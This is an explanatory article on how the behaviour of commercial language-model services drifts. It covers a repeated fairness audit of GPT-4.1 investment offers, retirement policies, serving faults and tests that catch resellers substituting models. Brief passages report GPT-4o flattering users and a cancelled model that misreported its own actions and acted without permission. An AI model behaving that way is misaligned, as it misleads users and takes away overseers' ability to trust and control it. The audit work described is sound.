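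An auditor who tested ChatGPT for flattery every Wednesday would have found the same model on 23 and 30 April and missed the update between them, which a Saturday test would have caught in full effect. A monthly test on a random day had about a one in six chance of falling within the five days affected by the update. An audit that ran throughout those days would have mixed answers from the old version, the new one, and the new one with different instructions.

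The auditor also would not have known to look, since OpenAI considered the update subtle and did not announce it in advance. Even on the right day, an audit would have missed the change if it did not test for flattery. OpenAI's own tests before the launch generally looked good because none of them measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

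In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Its later account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates.

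In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found these problems before the planned October release, so the public never got that version.

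A smaller change did reach the public that year, when users complained that ChatGPT had stopped calling them by name unless they asked it to. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports that OpenAI had instructed an earlier model to use names less often, admitted in December that it had gone too far, and began rolling out a fix. As with GPT-4 in 2023, the model still had the ability, but its default behavior had changed.

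## A fairness audit of GPT-4.1 repeated after one year

In 2023, OpenAI promised not to make changes that affect the outputs of a pinned model version. Facchini audited the fairness of one such version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, on 14 September 2025, then sent the same prompts to the model served under that name on 14 September 2026.

Each prompt told the model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. Only the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names included three female and three male names for each of six origins. The six universities were an elite one and a less prestigious one from each of three countries (Harvard and Utah, Oxford and Sussex, Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing every name with every university gave 216 founders. Each run prompted the model 25 times per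 founder, for a total of 5,400 calls.

The audit tested four models on the first date and six on the second. Five weeks later, on 18 and 19 October 2026, six models judged the original pitch and five new pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls. Every call had no conversation history. The 2025 and 2026 prompt files are byte-identical, so prompt wording cannot explain any change in the answers.

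### Nine effects under one name

GPT-4.1 invested in every founder, so the audit of this model compares amounts. The measure is Cohen's $d$, which expresses a gap in units of the ordinary spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean offer to one group} - \text{mean offer to the other}}{\text{standard deviation of the offers}}$$

In 2025, founders from elite universities received an average of 16,950 euros more than other founders. The standard deviation was about 36,000 euros, so $d$ was 0.47. A year later the gap was 12,966 euros and $d$ was 0.37. The table gives all nine effects. The origin effects compare each group with founders who have White American names, and the last two rows compare Chinese and British universities with American ones.

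| Effect on the amount ($d$) | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | p-value of the one-year change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.084 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.480 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.158 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.417 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.330 |
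| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.526 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.039 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.102 |

The advantage for French names disappeared, and the other four origin effects fell too. These five drops may reflect a single change, because all five effects are measured against the same six White American names. If GPT-4.1's outputs had only become more favorable to those six founders, every origin effect would have dropped.

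To find out whether the pattern as a whole had changed, Facchini tested the nine changes together:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{9}\,\hat\delta^{\top}\,\hat V^{-1}\,\hat\delta$$

Here $\hat\delta$ is the list of nine changes. The matrix $\hat V$ records how much each would vary by chance and how much they would vary together, so a shift in the shared comparison group does not count five times. With no real change, $F$ would usually be close to 1. It was 3.29, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 5 times in 1,000 (p = 0.005).

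That p-value is probably too small. The test estimates $\hat V$ from only 36 names, and tests of this kind reject too often when there are so few groups. Facchini used a resampling method designed for this problem on the single effects, but tested all nine together with an ordinary F-test. The study's main evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is therefore good but not overwhelming.

### Why no single change is significant

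Each run made 900 calls with French names. If the calls are independent, the fall of 0.30 has a 95 percent interval from 0.19 to 0.42, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a fall this large.

But the audit used only six French names, so the sample size for conclusions about French names in general is six. The 150 calls about Marie Martin measure accurately how GPT-4.1 treats a founder with that name, and another thousand would not show how it treats one called Camille Dubois. Facchini therefore used the name rather than the call as the unit of analysis, which gives the p-value of 0.015 in the table.

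Running nine tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 37 percent of the time. The Holm correction compensates by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. The corrected p-values are 0.13 for the French effect, 0.31 for the effect of a Chinese university and 0.59 for the elite effect.

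The study was unlikely to reach a different result. To have an 80 percent chance of passing the first step of this correction, an origin effect would have had to change by 0.34 to 0.47, and the elite effect by 0.23. The origin effects changed by at most 0.30, and the elite effect by 0.10. Using more names would have helped, but more repeats would have made little difference.

Failing such a test does not show that a change is absent, so Facchini also tested whether each effect had moved by less than 0.20. The elite effect passed, as did those for female founders, Latinx names, Roma names and British universities, but the other four did not. Even for the elite effect, passing is only modest reassurance, because a change of 0.20 would be more than two fifths of its original size.

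In an exploratory breakdown, the elite effect shrank mainly between Harvard and Utah, where the gap fell from 29,269 to 17,629 euros. The gaps between Oxford and Sussex (16,986 to 16,524 euros) and between Tsinghua and Harbin (4,596 to 4,746 euros) barely changed. An auditor who tested only British founders would have found almost no change in GPT-4.1.

### What the five-week repeat adds

The October run gives a rough estimate of how much the effects vary over a short period. GPT-4.1's elite effect was 0.38 in that run and 0.37 five weeks earlier, and no effect differed detectably between the two runs. The elite effect had changed ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks, and the French effect four times as much. For female founders, Kurdish names and Latinx names, the one-year change was at most 1.8 times the five-week change, so it may be ordinary variation.

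The ratio of ten is unusually high because the October run happened to differ by no more than 0.01. Random sampling alone would typically make two runs of an unchanged model differ by about 0.03, which would have given a ratio of three or four.

The 2025 audit also consisted of a single run, in September. Two runs from autumn 2026 agree with each other but differ from that one, which could be due to a lasting change at OpenAI or an unusual day in 2025.

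Other models were less stable. Claude Fable 5.1's elite effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over the five weeks, and this change remained significant after correction at the level of names (p = 0.009). The advantage roughly doubled, from about 37,000 to 71,000 euros. Offers of exactly 420,000 euros also rose from 5 to 28 percent of the model's answers. The prompts, the settings and the model name that the service returned were the same both times.

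GPT-5.6 Sol's effect halved over the same period, from 0.34 to 0.17. But it had already changed almost as much within a single run on 14 September, from 0.27 in the first half of the calls to 0.42 in the second. In 14 of the 16 runs on the original pitch, the two halves differed by less than 0.06. The 14 September difference is no longer significant after correction for the 32 exploratory tests Facchini ran, so it could be due to chance. Facchini interprets the drop from 0.34 to 0.17 as instability in the model rather than drift, which seems right.

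### When the model itself disappears

GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models that Facchini could call again. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 on 31 May 2026, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-call service two weeks earlier.

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audited service can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind the name but changes the serving set-up $s$, for example by adding a safety filter or changing default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name, which changes the weights $w$. An auditor cannot tell from the answers which kind of drift occurred, so Facchini claims only that the responses returned under the name GPT-4.1 had changed, without giving a cause.

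When a model becomes unavailable, a company using it usually moves to the provider's next one and may be tempted to rely on the old audit. The table compares the elite effect in each original model with the effect in its successor. Both OpenAI figures come from September 2026, but the other providers' original figures date from 2025, so other changes during that year could also have contributed to any differences.

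| Original and successor | Elite effect ($d$) | Elite advantage in euros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37, then 0.34 | 12,966, then 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42, then 0.41 | 32,141, then 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.24, then 0.77 | 31,421, then 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23, then 0.51 | 24,084, then 19,691 |

The two measures often disagree. Mistral's effect more than doubled in $d$ even though the advantage in euros fell, because the newer model's offers varied much less (their standard deviation dropped from 106,000 to 39,000 euros). For OpenAI, $d$ fell while the advantage in euros rose. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing both audits could therefore report either an increase or a decrease.

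From DeepSeek's older model to its newer one, the advantage for elite founders grew in funding rates but shrank in investment amounts. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than the rest, and the newer one 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the elite advantage fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. An auditor who looked only at the size of the investments would have recorded an improvement.

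When Facchini tested all nine effects together, every successor differed from its original. When Facchini tested each effect separately and corrected for multiple comparisons across all four pairs, only DeepSeek's effects for elite universities and female founders differed significantly.

### How far the study relies on stability itself

Every figure above summarises 5,400 calls as if they had come from one unchanging service. Facchini made the calls in blocks, each covering all 216 founders once. As with the interleaved CVs, this keeps a change partway through a run from favouring one group, but the run's result is then an average of the results before and after the change. The 0.34 reported for GPT-5.6 Sol lies between its 0.27 and 0.42, and may not describe either half of the day.

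In Claude's October run, the first 1,080 calls took 48 minutes and the remaining 4,320 took 18, so the service answered more than ten times as fast in the later part. It may just have been less busy, but if Anthropic had switched to a different serving set-up, the 0.88 would combine results from two set-ups.

The order matters more for the five additional pitches, which included bookkeeping software and a physiotherapy app. Within most models, the largest elite effect was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. Because all the models judged the six pitches in the same fixed order, Facchini cannot separate the influence of the pitch from that of the hour at which it was judged.

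The record of which model answered is also incomplete. From September 2026 on, Facchini's program saved the model name returned with each answer, but in 2025 it saved only the answers. For the other three original models, billing records from the month of the 2025 audit match the number of tokens sent to within a few percent. OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the 2025 answers is the program that requested it. A saved name would not have fully settled the question, because the name returned for Claude was the same in September and October even though its answers differed.

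The lack of repeats is a bigger weakness. With one run per model and date, we can't tell how much the elite effect normally varies from week to week. Claude's effect changed by 0.17 in five weeks. If GPT-4.1's can vary as much, a change of 0.10 over a year would not be unusual. Its October run is evidence against this, but that is a single observation. Running the audit on several days around each date would have shown the normal variation.

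Facchini acknowledges developing the theory after collecting the data from the first two dates. The study therefore shows that the data fit the theory, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

### A lasting bias and an expiring number

Facchini theorizes that a whole class of models can share a bias, but the evidence for it comes from one model on one date. Language models learn from similar records of what investors did, so they pick up the same preference for elite degrees. When a provider replaces a model, the new one still has the preference, but the earlier measurement no longer describes the model customers use.

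The evidence that the preference lasts is strong. The preference appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers and 13 months. Across the six pitches in October, it was positive in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch and significant in 33. The three results that were not significant all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Facchini chose this effect as the test case because it was likely to be large and common to all models, so it is a poor guide to how long biases last in general. The advantage for female founders, which was not the main test case, was also positive in all 16 runs, but the French advantage disappeared from a single model within a year. Because each origin had only six names, leaving out one name reversed the direction of at least one small origin effect in 13 of the 16 runs. ChatGPT had generated the names, and nobody had checked how people perceive them.

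How long a finding stays accurate also depends on what it claims. GPT-4.1 offered more to founders from elite universities on all three dates, but the effect was no longer 0.47 by the second. A finding about only the direction of a bias may hold for years, but a rule that depends on the size of the gap needs the number.

Facchini suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class. This would have worked for elite universities, but it cannot establish how the next, untested model will behave. DeepSeek's shift from larger investments to more frequent ones shows how much a new model can change while the direction stays the same.

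### What providers promise

On 29 October 2026, Facchini reviewed the public documents and contracts of the five providers and Together AI and classified 43 passages. The notice these six companies promise before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months. No contract guarantees that a model will stay the same, and all six companies reserve the right to change or discontinue the service.

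OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for such models unless safety or compliance requires less. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. It gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3 that year. The shutdown means that nobody can repeat Facchini's audit of GPT-4.1 on its second anniversary in September 2027, except perhaps a customer who pays for the dedicated capacity that OpenAI offers in some cases. Mistral also promises six months' notice but gave only three months for Mistral Large 2411.

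Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, it reported in its changelog that requests for that name now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that had pinned the older name would have started receiving answers from the newer model without an error message. When Facchini requested the newer model directly on 18 October, its elite effect was 0.61, compared with 0.41 for the older one in September.

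Anthropic makes a more precise promise in *Model IDs and versioning*, which states that the weights behind a model name never change, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can, occasionally producing small differences in behaviour. For example, Facchini found that on 1 July 2026 Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 after an interruption, with the same weights and a new safety filter. The five-week change in Fable 5.1 could have a similar cause, though no document records one.

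Facchini concludes that only Anthropic promises a fixed version without restrictions. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* comes close. It rules out "silent updates" for generally available models, but warns that they can still reach customers who use a general name such as mistral-medium-latest, which switches to each new version.

For GPT-4.1, the documents give a possible explanation but no date. OpenAI says it may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, and that each update changes the system fingerprint, a code returned with every answer. The 2023 promise therefore covers less than a customer might have assumed. Facchini did not record the fingerprint and recommends that future audits do.

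Providers can also change their deprecation policies. In September 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed that each new model would stay available for at least a year. The current edition, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days' notice. It still lists an earliest retirement date for new models about a year after release, but calls that date tentative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was available while the six-month promise was in effect, but in August 2025 Anthropic gave its users 11 weeks' notice.

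Even the settings used in an audit can become unavailable. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 wherever the provider allowed it. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its interface dated 21 October, which returns an error if a request includes it.

### New York's one-year rule

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. According to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, an employer must have its hiring tool audited every year and publish a summary of the latest results, along with the date it started using the tool. The law does not require a new audit when the model behind the tool changes.

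Suppose an employer had its tool audited in September 2025, and the tool ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 through Together AI. Together AI withdrew the model in May 2026, four months before the audit would have expired. The tool's maker would have had to switch to another model or another host, while the published audit summary stayed on the employer's website.

The numbers could then be badly wrong. Audits under Local Law 144 divide each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. They don't cover university as a category, but the same calculation works for Facchini's founders. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded about 62 percent of founders from elite universities and 56 percent of the others, a ratio of 0.89. Its successor funded about 91 and 57 percent, a ratio of 0.63. The law sets no pass mark, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination,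 so the older model would have looked acceptable and the newer one would not.

Employers may feel little pressure to audit even once a year. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

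### Europe's rule about substantial changes

Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Article 72 requires the maker to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance, or one that alters its intended purpose.

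As of December 2026, makers of hiring tools do not yet have to meet these requirements. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes employment among them. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, says the duty to monitor systems began on 2 August 2026, but that duty can have little effect on hiring tools before the others begin. The Act's list does not include venture screening, the subject of Facchini's audit.

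A rule based on events suits a changing model better than a fixed year does, but its application can be disputed. If Google redirects a model name and the hiring tool's rejections change, that could be a substantial modification. The maker could argue that it had foreseen updates to the underlying model in its original assessment. Article 111(2) also exempts tools already on the market in December 2027 until their design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether a new model behind an old name counts if the maker did nothing.

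The maker also has to learn of the change. Facchini argues that the Act leaves the underlying model under its provider's control and correctly notes that it sets no notice period. The maker could still demand notice of changes through the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires, in which the supplier of a component promises the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. Article 53 also requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation for such makers up to date. Facchini found no clause requiring such notice in any public contract, though privately negotiated contracts may differ.

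Facchini proposes that a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint should trigger a new audit, and that every answer should include an identifier for the version that produced it. A redirect like Google's would then have led to a new audit within days. A trigger based on announcements would have missed whatever happened to GPT-4.1 between the two Septembers, and to Claude in five weeks, because neither provider announced anything that explains the change. A hiring company would have to keep testing the model to notice such changes.

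## Different servers and providers behind one model name

One model name can cover several systems at the same time. In August 2025, two people who sent the same prompt to Claude Sonnet 4 could get answers of different quality because their requests reached different servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three faults that caused this.

The longest-lasting fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of the model that could read a million tokens at once. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributes requests among servers sent many more there, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had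 at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platforms by 16 September.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips (TPUs) began to make models give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English might have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

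The remaining fault came from new code for choosing tokens, for which Anthropic gives two dates, 25 and 26 August. To save time, the TPUs used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the search returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was fixed. The fault affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic undid the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus on 12 September.

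An auditor's chance of noticing any of these problems depended on where she bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. The two TPU faults affected neither service.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints were inconsistent because each fault had different symptoms and affected a different share of requests. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load change. It has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems. This matters especially for misrouting, because no test sent straight to a healthy server can detect it.

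Claude Code had similar trouble in spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to be brief, which lowered the score on one evaluation by about 3 percent. Each change affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. An auditor who opened a new session for every question, which is normally good practice, would never have triggered the bug in idle sessions.

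### When every repeat reaches the same server

Anthropic describes its routing in 2025 as "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. The company doesn't say whether new conversations from the same account would also have gone to that server. If so, an auditor who repeated a query would have received consistent but misleading answers.

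Suppose 16 percent of requests to the hiring model go to a faulty server, which fails to give a usable answer half the time. The rest go to healthy servers, which fail 5 percent of the time. The pooled failure rate is

$$0.16 \times 0.50 + 0.84 \times 0.05 = 0.122$$

or 12.2 percent, and no server has that rate. If the service routes every request independently, an auditor who sends 100 requests will measure roughly 12 percent. That is a fair average over all requests, but it tells her nothing about the two kinds of server. If all her requests stick to one server, she has a 16 percent chance of measuring about 50 percent and an 84 percent chance of measuring about 5 percent. With 5 failures in 100, her 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 11 percent, so it excludes the true average.

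Comparisons can have much larger errors. If she sends Anna's CVs in one session and Aisha's in another, there is a 27 percent chance (2 × 0.16 × 0.84) that the sessions reach different kinds of server. She would then find a gap of about 45 percentage points in failure rates that the names did not cause.

A change in the mix of servers can also look like drift. When the share of misrouted requests rises from 0.8 to 16 percent, the pooled failure rate rises from 5.4 to 12.2 percent. An auditor who tests before and after the rise will see the failure rate more than double, although neither kind of server has changed.

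The auditor should spread her queries over many independent sessions, preferably from different accounts and places. If the faulty server takes 16 percent of the traffic, she needs 18 sessions for a 95 percent chance that at least one reaches it. If it takes 0.8 percent, she needs about 370. She should also compare the number of failures across sessions. If she sends ten requests in each session and every server fails 12.2 percent of the time, the number of failures per session has a variance of about 1.1. If sticky routing instead ties each session to one of the two kinds of server, the variance is about 3.5. The pooled average is the same in both cases, so she needs the count for each session to tell them apart.

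### Comparing a service with a reference copy

For some models, an auditor can get a trustworthy copy to compare with the service. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, and many companies sell access to them. To cut costs, a company may quantise the model, storing its weights with less precision so that it needs less hardware. This changes the answers, sometimes only slightly.

The test that Gao and colleagues call Model Equality Testing starts from the null hypothesis that the reference copy $P$ and the service $Q$ have the same output distribution for each prompt in a chosen set. It measures the difference between them with the maximum mean discrepancy, averaged over the prompts:

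$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The kernel $k$ measures how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues use one based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where both answers have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text):

$$k(y,y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

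The first two terms are the average similarity of two answers from the same source, and the last is the similarity of answers from different sources. If the sources are identical, the terms cancel. A permutation test on the source labels gives the p-value.

Unlike a simple count of matches, this discrepancy can distinguish a reference copy that says "yes" half the time from a service that always says "yes". Two answers from the reference copy match half the time, two from the service always match, and one from each match half the time, so the discrepancy is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

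The Hamming kernel can still miss some differences because it compares each position separately. If one model answers AA or BB with equal probability and another answers AB or BA with equal probability, the discrepancy is zero, although they never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels that can detect every difference need far more data. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantised and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own output). The test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

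A summer 2024 study tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. It flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, since both are common ways to run the model. Eleven endpoints were flagged: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The outputs of Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, and they were also less varied.

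All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it quantised models. Either it hadn't quantised the models tested, or the effect was too small to detect. Percy Liang, one of the study's authors, co-founded Together AI. The study declares this and states that no provider saw the work before publication.

A service can fail a test even when the company hasn't swapped the model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tried Model Equality Testing on five models in six set-ups that an honest company might use, which varied the system prompt, temperature and retrieved documents. The test detected all 60 substitutions, but it also flagged the correct model in 29 of 30 trials. In a sense it was right, because those set-ups do change the output distribution. The test checks whether the service behaves like the reference, while a customer who suspects fraud wants to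 know whether the weights are the same.

*DiFR* (2025) summarises a related test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates about 100 more answers on a local copy of the model and uses the copy's token probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

### Catching a model that answers only some requests

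A company that wants to save money doesn't have to replace a model completely. It can send a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to a cheaper model $R$ and the rest to the advertised model $P$, so that customers get

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon R$$

Sending a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests to a cheaper model has the same form as the faulty-server example, and it is hard to detect with Model Equality Testing. The maximum mean discrepancy is a squared distance, so mixing multiplies it by $\varepsilon^2$. The discrepancy is about one fortieth of its value under full replacement when 16 percent of requests go to the cheaper model, and one four-hundredth when 5 percent do.

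Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look instead for individual answers that the advertised model would almost never give. They ask for random numbers or strings, because language models are bad at being random and each has its own habits. If the cheaper model gives a telltale answer with probability $q$, and the advertised model practically never does, the chance of seeing at least one in $m$ requests is

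$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon q)^m$$

If every answer from the substitute model identifies it ($q = 1$) and 5 percent of requests are substituted, 59 requests give a 95 percent chance of detecting the substitution. Halving the share of substituted requests roughly doubles the number needed. If the two models differ only in how often they return each number, so that no single answer identifies the substitute, halving the share quadruples the number needed.

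In their experiments with commercial models, the median number of requests needed to separate honest from mixed services was about 64, 32, 16 and 8 for substitution rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they measure how well the evidence ranks the two kinds of service, before the auditor sets a threshold for accusing anyone. The version meant for real use sent 80 requests and detected a 30 percent substitution rate 85 percent of the time, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of honest cases. That detection rate covers 218 of 272 pairs of models. In the other 54, the models were too closely related or the advertised model's behavior was not distinctive enough.

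Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, designed an even simpler test for customers of resellers, companies that sell access to other companies' models. It works as follows:

1. The auditor writes five prompts that each ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours.
2. She sends each prompt 1,000 times to the model's official service and stores how often it picks each option.
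3. She sends each prompt 50 times to the reseller, 250 requests in all.
4. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts and gives a p-value $p_j$.
5. She combines the five p-values into one number:

$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\bigl[\pi\,(\tfrac12 - p_j)\bigr]$$

The tangent is zero for a p-value of 0.5 and very large for one close to zero, so one prompt with a very small p-value can determine the result. If four prompts have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.0001, the combined p-value is about 0.0005. This helps when two models tend to pick the same colours but different numbers.

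Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. Even for the hardest pair, in which Tencent's hy3 stood in for GLM-5.3, the average p-value was about 0.005. For the four models whose costs they analysed, one audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time expense of up to 96 cents for the reference answers. In simulations of a service that sent half its requests to a substitute, estimates of that share were typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and less than 2 with 500.

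The test is cheap, but it is as sensitive to settings as Model Equality Testing. When Miao and colleagues told the correct DeepSeek model to answer in lower case or in a particular data format, the test rejected it at least 99 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more robust and passed at least 69 percent of the time after minor changes. A reseller that adds one standing instruction could therefore fail while serving the model it advertises. Miao and colleagues also tested only models whose identity they knew, not working resellers. Their estimate of the substituted share assumes that each request has the same independent chance of going to the substitute, which would not hold under sticky routing.

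### What auditors found at resellers in 2026

Resellers offer many companies' models through one account, often at a discount or in countries where the official service isn't available. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten resellers. They trained a classifier to recognise models by their answers to 55 questions, and sent each question five times. On OpenAI's own service, the classifier correctly identified 97 percent of GPT-5's answers. Of the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, three scored above 94 percent and three scored below 50 percent, the lowest at 13 percent.

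One altered system could produce a score of 48 percent, so the score doesn't show that GPT-5 wrote 48 percent of the answers. A change in the system fingerprint, the code that OpenAI returns with its answers, hints more directly that several systems are behind one name. In test conversations of 25 turns with GPT-4o, OpenAI's service returned a single fingerprint, while eight of the ten resellers returned at least two, and one of them returned four.

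These services also affect research. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They audited eight models at each of three services, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprinting test, which identifies a model from its answers to a few chosen questions. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. When they tried the test on substitutions they had set up themselves, it missed 5 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine endpoints, so errors in the method are unlikely to explain 11 failures. Model Equality Testing missed 19 percent of the same substitutions.

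One of their medical questions shows that agreement between repeated runs can prove little. In it, a patient in labour with major bleeding asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for her. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct next step in all three runs, while all three resellers chose the same wrong answer every time. An auditor would have found no inconsistency by repeating the question or by comparing one reseller with another.

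On the full set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent at Google and about 37 percent at each of two resellers, yet the fingerprinting test identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The resellers may have served the right weights with damaging settings, or the test may have been wrong; the answers alone aren't enough to tell which. At one reseller, GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model, on the fingerprinting test. Qwen2.5-7B scores 11 points lower than the real GPT-4o mini on competition mathematics but within 2 points of it on a hard science test, so a customer who checked only the science score would not have noticed the difference.

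Fang and colleagues designed a test to be less sensitive to settings. They ask for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows, and keep the questions that it answers the same way every time, including those it always gets wrong. A different model is unlikely to repeat the same mistakes. Across six resellers, 7 of 28 endpoints disagreed with the official answers more than chance would explain. Six of the seven were for Claude models, which were among the most expensive in the test, and none was for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek or Gemini.

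Seven resellers each sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version at five of them and the more expensive version at one. This fits the idea that resellers substitute models to save money, though Fang and colleagues rightly say that finding the cause would require other evidence.

None of these audits can establish how common substitution is in general, because the researchers chose a small number of mostly anonymous services. Their results do show that a paper or an audit based on a reseller's "GPT-5" may describe another model.

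### Services that switch between systems by design

Some services openly use several systems. OpenRouter, for example, can switch to another provider if the first is unavailable. When Fang and colleagues collected reference answers through OpenRouter, they fixed the provider for each model and turned this fallback off, because otherwise the reference could have mixed answers from different providers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers serving one open-weight model through OpenRouter and could distinguish them in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to quantisation and to the software that runs the model.

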